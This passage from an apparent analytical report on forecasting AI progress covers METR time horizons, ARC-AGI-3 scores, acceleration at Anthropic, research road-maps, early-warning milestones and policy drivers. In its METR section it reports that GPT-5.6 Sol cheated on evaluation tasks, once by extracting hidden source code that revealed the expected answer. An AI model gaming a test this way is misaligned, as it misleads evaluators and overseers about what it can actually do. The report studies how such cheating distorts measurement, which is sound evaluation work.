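Small experiments may not reveal the jump either. Suppose one technique doubles efficiency at every scale. Another improves it 1.2 times in a small test and 1.5 times in a test ten times larger. The first looks better in both tests, but if the second technique's gain keeps growing by a quarter with each tenfold increase in scale, it will reach about 4.6 times at a million times the original scale. A scanner should therefore compare a technique's gain at two scales and treat a rising gain as a weak signal, even when it is small. University researchers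 often cannot afford the larger test.

### Time horizons

Analysts can also measure what a finished model can do without knowing how its developer trained it. METR does this in units of human working time, a method that it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It estimates the time for tasks without reliable records.
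2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

For a task that takes a person time t, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50 per cent time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80 per cent time horizon is therefore only half an hour. The LEAP panellists were forecasting horizons at 80 per cent success, which is why their numbers were so much smaller than those that usually make the news.

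A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) cites METR's 50 per cent time horizons, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase amounts to about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every 3.1 months.

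The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, dates the 4-minute horizon to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Starting there adds a year with hardly any progress and lengthens the doubling time to 4.7 months. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it estimated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The end point is also uncertain; Lee gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model that February.

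Projecting both rates forward from 12 hours shows how quickly they diverge:

| Date | Doubling every 3.1 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 29 hours | 22 hours |
| November 2026 | 90 hours | 45 hours |
| February 2027 | 175 hours | 70 hours |

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

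| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The June projections of 22 and 29 hours both fall inside the first two intervals, so an analyst cannot tell from the measurement which trend is right, or whether either is. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

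METR has too few long tasks to measure long time horizons reliably. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An estimate of 90 hours read off the trend therefore depends more on extrapolation than on testing.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nearly three of the 7.5 doublings in the British figures fall within the 2-to-30-minute range.

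METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR compares a person doing one of these tasks to a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

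In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters have misjudged the growth rate as well as the level. He points to internal data from OpenAI, where the 80 per cent horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a serious problem for using the trend to predict changes in employment, though the data cover only five months at one company. METR's earlier work found similar exponential growth in several fields, from very different starting levels.

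METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

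### How quickly a benchmark can fall

A time horizon combines results from many tasks, which smooths out sudden changes. Scores on a single benchmark, or standard test, can rise much faster. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that each person had one attempt at an environment, and that the organisers kept only environments that at least two people had solved.

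Leading models scored under 1 per cent when the benchmark launched in March 2026. The table combines later scores that ARC Prize published on its results page and in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
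| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% (62.7% on the standard setup) |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% (70.3% on the standard setup) |

The two highest scores came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 percentage points and cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to $19,000. A horizon-scanner who saw only the standard result would have underestimated what the model could already do with better software.

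Even on the standard setup, scores rose from below 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent in about four months. Someone who had waited for a clear sign, such as the 7.78 per cent score in July, would have had eight weeks of warning before a model almost completed the benchmark.

Such jumps may occur because small errors compound over long tasks. Suppose an environment requires 50 correct moves in a row. A model that gets each move right 90 per cent of the time will finish about 0.5 per cent of attempts, while one that is right 99 per cent of the time will finish about 60 per cent. The score stays near zero through years of improvement and then rises sharply. Scanners can get more warning by recording how far models progress before they fail, as well as whether they finish.

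They should also check results from several developers. In October, when OpenAI's best model had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42 per cent. Anyone who had tested only Meta's model would have thought nothing had changed since the spring.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI companies hold some of the most important evidence about the speed of progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up and how much of any speedup came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

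METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

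Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that, in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a gain in one person's productivity need not speed up the company as much. For example, if researchers spend half of a project working and half waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes their work 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

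METR also tried to measure the effect on individuals directly in a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The pilot randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a poll, but the pilot covered only one task, and because both groups used AI, it cannot show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

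The doubling at Anthropic is also open to doubt. METR acknowledged that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But the pace could increase again if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding.

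Readers cannot examine most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

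That is a reasonable argument for withholding technical methods, but withholding them leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement about a question in which Anthropic has a commercial interest. METR found that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An official could reasonably take the doubling as a serious warning and plan for the possibility that it is right, while regarding the 1.9 figure as uncertain.

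Scanners who follow only released models will also learn of an acceleration late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could also fit one large jump followed by the usual rate of progress. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models.

Companies could publish some measurements without giving away their methods. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI released figures showing how the perplexity of its models after initial training had improved over time, and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. To work out how much of the improvement came from algorithms, outsiders would also need to know how much computation each model used and have results for all the models on the same text.

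## Road-maps of research steps and early-warning milestones

Researchers draw road-maps to work out which steps in AI research are still missing and which missing step would make the others easier, since measurements show only how far AI has come. They can then search the map for early-warning milestones, the advances that many later ones depend on.

### A road-map for copying a brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) mapped one possible route to a machine with human abilities, which is to scan a particular brain in detail and run a software copy of it. They wrote the road-map after a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, where specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing discussed what the project would need.

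The copy has to be an emulation, which behaves like the original because the same processes happen inside it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

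Sandberg and Bostrom thought engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, as long as they knew how its parts affect one another. This gave brain emulation a well-defined goal and a list of parts to work through. They wrote that in AI, by contrast, nobody had "any clear metric of how far we are from success".

Sandberg and Bostrom worked backwards from the goal of emulating a human brain in software. Researchers would have to scan a brain, turn the images into a software model and run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom split these three capabilities into 20 smaller ones, such as tracing nerve cells through the images, identifying the connections between cells and simulating a body. Their milestones were to emulate the brain of a simple worm, then an insect or snail, then a mouse or rat, then a larger mammal and finally a human.

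The biggest open question was how much detail a copy of a brain needs. Most people at the workshop expected the answer to fall within the range below. The years are the earliest in which Sandberg and Bostrom thought a $1 million computer could run a human brain.

| What the model has to include | Calculations per second | Year, if prices follow supercomputers | Year, if prices follow ordinary computers |
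|---|---|---|---|
| When each nerve cell fires, and the strength of its connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Also the electrical state of each part of the cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also the chemicals in each part of the cell | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

Even on the faster price trend, the date varies by 25 years depending on the level of detail needed, which is unknown. The 2019 date was too early, because even at the low precision used in AI training, 10¹⁸ calculations per second would take about a thousand H100 chips, which came out in 2022 and cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

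Sandberg and Bostrom expected scanning, image processing and modelling to advance together, each creating demand for the others, and saw no single technology that had to come first. They thought the most likely obstacles were limited computing power and limited funding for large automated scanning facilities.

### The same map after 17 years

Zanichelli and colleagues went back to the 2008 road-map and found large advances in every capability it needed.

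| Capability | Earlier | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording nerve cells with electrodes | A few hundred at once | Several thousand |
| Recording nerve cells with light | A few thousand at once | About a million, in mice |
| Complete wiring diagrams | A worm with about 300 nerve cells | Adult fruit flies with about 140,000 |
| Cost of mapping one nerve cell | $16,500, for the first worm diagram | About $100, for young zebrafish |

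Progress towards the milestones themselves was much slower. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate, and scientists had already published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986. By 2025 computer models could reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but Zanichelli and colleagues still list a validated emulation of a small animal as a goal.

A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not how they behave. The 2008 road-map included the milestone of showing that researchers can deduce a cell's function from a scan of preserved tissue, but nobody has done this. Researchers therefore need recordings from living animals, preferably the same animals whose brains they later map, and such paired data are extremely rare. Unlike Sandberg and Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat recording live activity as one of the three main capabilities.

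They also disagree with the 2008 forecast about computers. For mammal brains, the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed of the links between chips, and the shortage of data is a more basic problem than either. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the parts well but misjudged which would be slowest. Anyone who had used the map to track progress by computing power would have greatly overestimated how far the project had come.

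Definitions can also change while a map is in use. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as "whole-brain" if it covers more than 90 per cent of nerve cells at once, but the web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires 95 per cent. This does not matter yet, because the best recordings cover about half of a worm's nerve cells and about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain. But a recording that covered 92 per cent would meet only the first definition.

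Advances in AI have already changed the road-map. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Having people correct the computer's tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of 70 million nerve cells. Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that better AI had cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging for blocks of one cubic millimetre. A mouse brain contains more than 400 such blocks, so the saving may not carry over in full.

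Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned the possibility that AI would overtake brain emulation, and it did. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and the Allen Institute, an American centre for brain research, thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades away. The small workforce is a reason to distrust the dates, since a road-map's schedule depends on how many people work on its steps.

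### National priorities and a company's deadlines

Some documents called road-maps contain little about the order of steps. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) came out of an effort by two American computing organisations to agree on what AI researchers should work on and what the government should pay for. Gil and Selman led the effort, and Selman had earlier co-chaired the AAAI panel on AI's long-term future.

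*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* sets three research priorities. "Integrated intelligence" means combining separate AI skills and building shared stores of knowledge that machines can use. "Meaningful interaction" covers cooperation between people and machines. "Self-aware learning" means building systems that can estimate their own uncertainty and learn from small amounts of data.

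The recommendations are much more specific about institutions. Gil and Selman proposed national research centres with ten years of funding, each supporting about 100 academics, 200 engineers and 500 students. They also wanted laboratories inside working hospitals, homes and schools. They argued that progress would suffer if universities lacked data and computers, because universities ask many of the fundamental questions while companies concentrate on practical, near-term results.

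A plan like this helps a government decide where to spend money, but it is much less useful for judging how close an advance is, because a priority such as "meaningful interaction" has no defined point of completion. The plan also reflects the interests of the researchers who wrote it, many of whom would benefit from the funding. Their advice may still be right, but a horizon scanner shouldn't treat a list of what researchers want to study as a list of what progress requires.

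In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

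The company based this verdict on its own measurements, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. By mid-August, its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. In June, they had still been doing less work than people, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The agents wrote code, ran experiments and fixed technical problems, but seldom did high-level planning.

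Agent-workdays measure effort, so an agent that spends a day on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI's definition of an intern also does not specify how often the system must succeed. In November, however, the company estimated that during October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

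An intern who needed someone to step in on half of all morning-long tasks would not be very impressive. But the definition allows for human direction, and researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. OpenAI can fairly claim to have a system that does some multi-day tasks with supervision. The definition doesn't give a required success rate, so we can't use it to decide whether that system counts as an intern.

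OpenAI, like the semiconductor industry, sets target dates for its own work. It can move computing power and staff towards the March 2028 goal and decide what counts as meeting it. The timetable is useful to outsiders because it shows where a leading company is putting its effort. They would learn more from the date if OpenAI named a test for the automated researcher now and let somebody else run it.

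### Finding the milestones that matter most

A road-map can contain dozens of milestones, too many to watch closely. Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a way to pick out the few that would give early warning of a major change.

Some advances open the way to many others. For example, training methods for neural networks with many layers led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Someone who had recognised the importance of those methods could have expected progress in all three.

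The method begins with a choice of event, such as a particular harm or a research breakthrough. It then has three steps:

1. **Collect milestones.** Organisers ask experts what stands between current technology and the event. Each expert answers only from experience. A machine-learning researcher describes where today's methods fail, and a psychologist describes what people can do that machines can't. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone, and may survey a larger group to check that the milestones are widely accepted.
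2. **Draw the dependencies.** The experts put the milestones on a directed graph, which is a diagram of points joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts may decide that it means something stronger, such as that B is impossible without A. They can draw separate graphs and merge them in discussion, or draw one together and vote when they disagree.
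3. **Pick the early-warning milestones.** The experts look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks, which are milestones that every route to something important has to pass through.

The example below has seven milestones. The event is an AI agent doing an office job for a month with nobody checking its work. For simplicity, any one incoming arrow is enough to make a milestone possible.

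| Milestone | Its arrows lead to | Number of arrows | Milestones it leads to in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Remembers facts accurately for months | C, D, E | 3 | 5 |
| B. Uses ordinary office software | C | 1 | 3 |
| C. Keeps a firm's accounts | F | 1 | 2 |
| D. Deals with returning customers | F | 1 | 2 |
| E. Negotiates with suppliers | F | 1 | 2 |
| F. Finds and corrects its own mistakes | G | 1 | 1 |
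| G. Works for a month with nobody checking | None | 0 | 0 |

An agent could keep accounts by remembering the figures itself or by using accounting software that stores them, so both A and B lead to C. Experience with any of the three jobs could teach developers how to get an agent to correct its own mistakes.

Memory (A) is an early-warning milestone because it has the most arrows. If it arrives, three kinds of work become possible at once. Correcting mistakes (F) has only one arrow, so counting arrows would miss it, but it is a bottleneck because no route to G remains if the experts cross it out. If they cross out A instead, developers can still reach G through B, C and F.

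An organisation would want to watch for both memory and self-correction in agents. Memory comes early enough to leave time to prepare, though much could still go wrong before an agent works unsupervised. Self-correction is strong evidence that unsupervised work is close, but it leaves little time to act.

One new arrow can also change the graph a great deal. For example, an expert might point out that an agent could keep its memories in an ordinary database, so B also leads to A. Office software would then lead, directly or indirectly, to all six other milestones, though A would still have more arrows of its own. Or a firm might use a second AI system to check the first one's accounts. That would add an arrow from C to G, and F would no longer be a bottleneck.

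### Two illustrations

Cremer and Whittlestone applied the method to two cases. Neither was a full trial.

Cremer and Whittlestone's first example was the use of AI to manipulate voters. They suggested interviewing people who run online political campaigns, including those who operate fake accounts, about what technology still prevents them from doing. The interviewees might answer that voters stop talking to a social-media bot once they realise what it is. Experts in language technology, child development and evolution would then map the steps to a more convincing bot. Cremer and Whittlestone gave sentiment analysis, software that detects the emotion in text, as an example of a milestone that might turn out to be an early warning.

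They didn't carry out these interviews, and honest answers might be hard to get, since people who manipulate elections have good reason not to explain their methods. The assumed bottleneck did turn out to be temporary. ChatGPT, which could hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject, came out less than two years after they published. Developers achieved this with general language training, so someone watching progress in sentiment analysis might have had no special warning.

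The second illustration was high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. For milestones they used limitations of deep learning from Cremer's 25 interviews. Their appendix defines 34, from common sense and grammar to learning continuously from new data.

The experts supplied the milestones, but Cremer and Whittlestone alone drew the arrows between them. The graph therefore lacks the discussion among varied experts on which the method relies. They called it far from definitive and tentatively picked out three early-warning candidates:

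- **Representations that allow variable-binding:** the system separates the parts of what it perceives and can attach any content to a general placeholder. They expected this to support grammar, mathematical reasoning, the forming of concepts and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory:** the system stores knowledge in a form that it can find, reuse and correct later. They expected this to support continuous learning, reasoning by analogy and coping with complex surroundings where feedback comes late.
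- **Positing unobservables:** the system uses ideas that it can't see directly in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions. They expected this to support reasoning about cause and effect.

### How the three candidates fared

Cremer and Whittlestone published their graph in February 2021, so nearly six years of progress now bear on it.

To understand "Ann gave Ben the key", a system needs **variable binding**, the ability to keep track of who gave and who received, even with names it has never seen. By 2020 language models could write mostly grammatical text. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, 2023) found that several models mark a name and the facts about it with matching internal labels. AI's big successes in mathematics came only in 2025 and 2026.

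Binding therefore came before advanced mathematics, as the graph predicted. Whether it also came before grammar is unclear, because Feng and Steinhardt's date only marks when they found the mechanism, and earlier models may have had it. Binding emerged from ordinary training on text, so a scanner waiting for a new type of AI with built-in symbols would have missed it.

**Flexible memory.** Later abilities clearly arrived without the kind of advance in memory that many of the experts had in mind. Most language models that companies released after 2021 stopped learning after training, so a user's correction didn't permanently change the model. They still became good at reading long texts and drawing analogies. Developers worked around the problem by letting models take in much more text at once and write notes to themselves, much like the database in the office example.

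The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that memory still mattered, since GPT-6 Astra did much better at those unfamiliar games when the software around it preserved more of its earlier work. Cremer and Whittlestone seem to have been right that better memory would help AI cope with new surroundings. A scanner who looked for better memory only inside the model would have missed this improvement, because it came from the surrounding software.

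**Positing unobservables.** Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one such story, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the child has to predict that the owner will look in the old place. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 tasks of this kind. Older models solved none, and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children.

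But Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to such stories, such as making the container transparent, could make an earlier model fail. Whether the milestone had been reached in 2023 therefore depends on the test. Reasoning about cause and effect improved in the same years, through much the same training, so the supposed warning did not clearly come before what it was meant to warn of.

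The graph got some relationships right but would have given little usable warning. Most of its 34 milestones lacked a test, so nobody could say when they were reached. Developers mostly improved many abilities together by training larger models on more data, but the graph treated abilities as separate steps and had no milestone that was simply a much larger training run.

Ambiguous arrows make a road-map harder to judge fairly. If an arrow from A to B means that B is impossible without A, a single case of B arriving first refutes it, but if it means only that A helps with B, almost nothing can. Experts who use the method should choose one meaning for each arrow and write a test for each milestone before they start. For flexible memory, the test might require a system to learn a fact on Monday, accept a correction on Tuesday and use the corrected fact in a different task on Friday, in at least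 90 of 100 trials.

These results count against this particular graph more than against the method, since two people drew the graph as an illustration. The results also suggest, as Cremer and Whittlestone expected, that the method will work better for narrow events, where experts can define the steps, than for something as broad as human-level AI.

### Objections to the method

The graph may be wrong, because experts may leave out arrows or treat a group of separate problems as one milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone reply that having no shared graph is worse, because people will still act on private guesses about what leads to what. They suggest marking uncertain arrows, revising the graph as research continues and tracking how accurate its predictions are. This is a good answer as long as people remember how uncertain the graph is. An official may give more weight to a published diagram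 backed by 25 experts than to a colleague's hunch, even if the two are equally unreliable.

Monitoring early-warning milestones will produce false alarms. Cremer and Whittlestone would accept some, because spending slightly too much on monitoring is better than missing a major change. They therefore recommend a low bar for calling something an early-warning milestone. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to watch a milestone, and a timely warning that year would prevent $50 million of harm. Watching is worthwhile if the chance of such a warning is above 0.4 per cent. But this calculation leaves out lost credibility. After several false alarms, officials may ignore the next warning, so a low bar makes more sense for deciding what to monitor than for deciding when to sound an alarm.

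**The warning may come too late.** Cremer and Whittlestone concede that one advance may lead to others very quickly, and suggest adding expected times to the arrows. Late warning is probably the most serious objection today. ARC-AGI-3 scores gave eight weeks of warning, and a legislature can do very little in that time unless it has already decided what to do.

**The map may speed up the research.** A graph that shows which advance would open up the most others is also a good guide for anyone who wants to make that advance. Cremer and Whittlestone advise caution but expect the benefits of informing the public to outweigh this risk. They are probably right about leading AI companies, because those companies already study the weaknesses of their own models in detail. The danger is greater in a field without a shared plan, where a public map could help separate groups coordinate, as the first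 semiconductor road-map did.

The reply to this last objection depends on the public using the warnings. Cremer and Whittlestone want an early-warning milestone to prompt a public discussion, such as a citizens' jury, among the people the technology would affect. They point to Taiwan, where the government has consulted citizens online about complicated technology policy questions. They also admit a gap in their method: somebody has to choose the event before the experts can start, and citizens could help make that choice too.

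### Thresholds that trigger action

One way to deal with short warnings is to agree in advance what to do when a milestone arrives. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), of the RAND Corporation, advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to set triggers for reconsidering their plans. Their two examples of triggers are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

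Whether the trigger for AI research has been reached depends on how automation is measured. At OpenAI in August, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human one, or 76 per cent of all workdays. A government that measured automation by effort would have found the trigger already met, while one that measured who chose the research directions would have found it far off, because agents seldom did high-level planning. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to agree on standard measurements of automation, since outsiders who rely on indirect signs will measure it much less accurately. They recognise that no company has much reason to go first.

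They also advise using different evidence for different decisions. Safety measures should be based on what AI systems can do, because waiting until harm occurs would be too late. Help for workers can respond to changes in the labour market as they appear. They consider annual reviews too slow for the fastest scenarios and recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

Leading AI companies have built similar triggers into their safety policies since 2023. The policies list dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model has them. These capability thresholds usually describe the dangerous ability itself, whereas Cremer and Whittlestone's early-warning milestones come earlier on the road-map.

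Companies test for early signs that a model is approaching a threshold. In the first version of its policy, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training on a finished model. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a sixfold increase takes about eight months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in half that time, so the three-month rule is more useful.

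Companies can also act before they are sure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter safeguards to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but could no longer rule it out. This follows the reasoning behind Cremer and Whittlestone's low bar, and a false alarm would cost the company some money and cause some inconvenience.

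Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are harder to define. OpenAI's April 2025 policy gave two alternative indicators for its highest level. The leading indicator was an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator was a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months. The lagging indicator is easier to measure, but by the time it appears the company may have developed several more generations of models.

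Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes or expects the speed-up. METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

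Acting on an expected speed-up provides an early warning and leaves more time than waiting for OpenAI's lagging indicator. However, outsiders have to take the company's word for what it expects, whereas they can check an observed speed-up, at least in principle. Anthropic knows its unreleased models better than anyone else and decides when its expectations are high enough to meet the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences of meeting a threshold could delay declaring that it had done so. Outside evaluators could limit this discretion if the company wrote down in advance which results would lead it to expect an acceleration and let the evaluators see those results as they came in.

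## Tracking political, industrial and public forces

A road-map of research steps leaves out the people who pay for the research, license the chips and vote on where data centres can go. Scanners rarely have good figures for these forces. In this situation, Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016), from the British government, recommends driver analysis, which means sorting the forces by how much they matter and how uncertain they are.

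### Checklists and the grid

A checklist helps a group look beyond the forces it already follows. GO-Science uses PESTLE (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental). Another version, STEEPV, replaces the legal heading with values.

Dropping the legal heading could be a mistake when scanning AI developments. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that in September 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, warned AI companies of "massive product-liability exposure" if their products made a damaging cyberattack possible. Fear of lawsuits could delay a release even without a new law.

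GO-Science's *Driver Mapping* (2024) describes a workshop that takes about two and a half hours:

1. Groups of four to ten people write each driver on a sticky note, including the direction of change. "Sustained economic growth in China" is better than "The Economy".
2. They place the notes on a grid, with importance on one axis and the certainty of the outcome on the other.
3. Each group picks three to five top drivers from the important half, and the groups compare their grids.
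4. If there is time, they mark how much influence their own organisation has over each driver.

A driver's place on the grid suggests what to do about it. To track the driver, scanners also need an indicator, something they can look up on a set date. In the example below, imaginary British officials want to know how much computing power the largest AI developers will have in 2030.

| Driver | Importance | Outcome | What to do | Indicator |
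|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies commit more money to computing | High | Fairly certain | Act now | Commitments in company filings |
| The US tightens China's access to AI chips | High | Uncertain | Build scenarios | Computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad |
| More American towns reject data centres | High | Uncertain | Build scenarios | Gigawatts cancelled or delayed |
| British people become more afraid of AI | Low | Uncertain | Track | Answers to the same poll question each year |
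| US agencies rename AI "super intelligence" | Low | Fairly certain | Set aside | Wording of new federal rules |

The certainty axis shows how certain a driver's outcome is, not whether the driver exists. Opposition to data centres plainly exists, but nobody knows how much construction it will prevent. A driver's position also depends on the date and the question. Spending is fairly certain until about 2028, because companies have signed contracts and started building, but much less so after that. If the officials were instead planning the use of AI in British schools, public fear would move into the important half.

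The usefulness of an impact-uncertainty grid depends on which forces are listed in it. In *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Costa and Aparicio (2025) used software to sort academic papers into six topics, then rated each topic for impact and uncertainty. One topic was molecular medicine and cancer, but none was chip controls, investment or public opinion. All six were rated "high" for impact, so the impact ratings did not distinguish between them. Ranking the topics against one another would have required deciding which mattered most.

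### Export controls on chips

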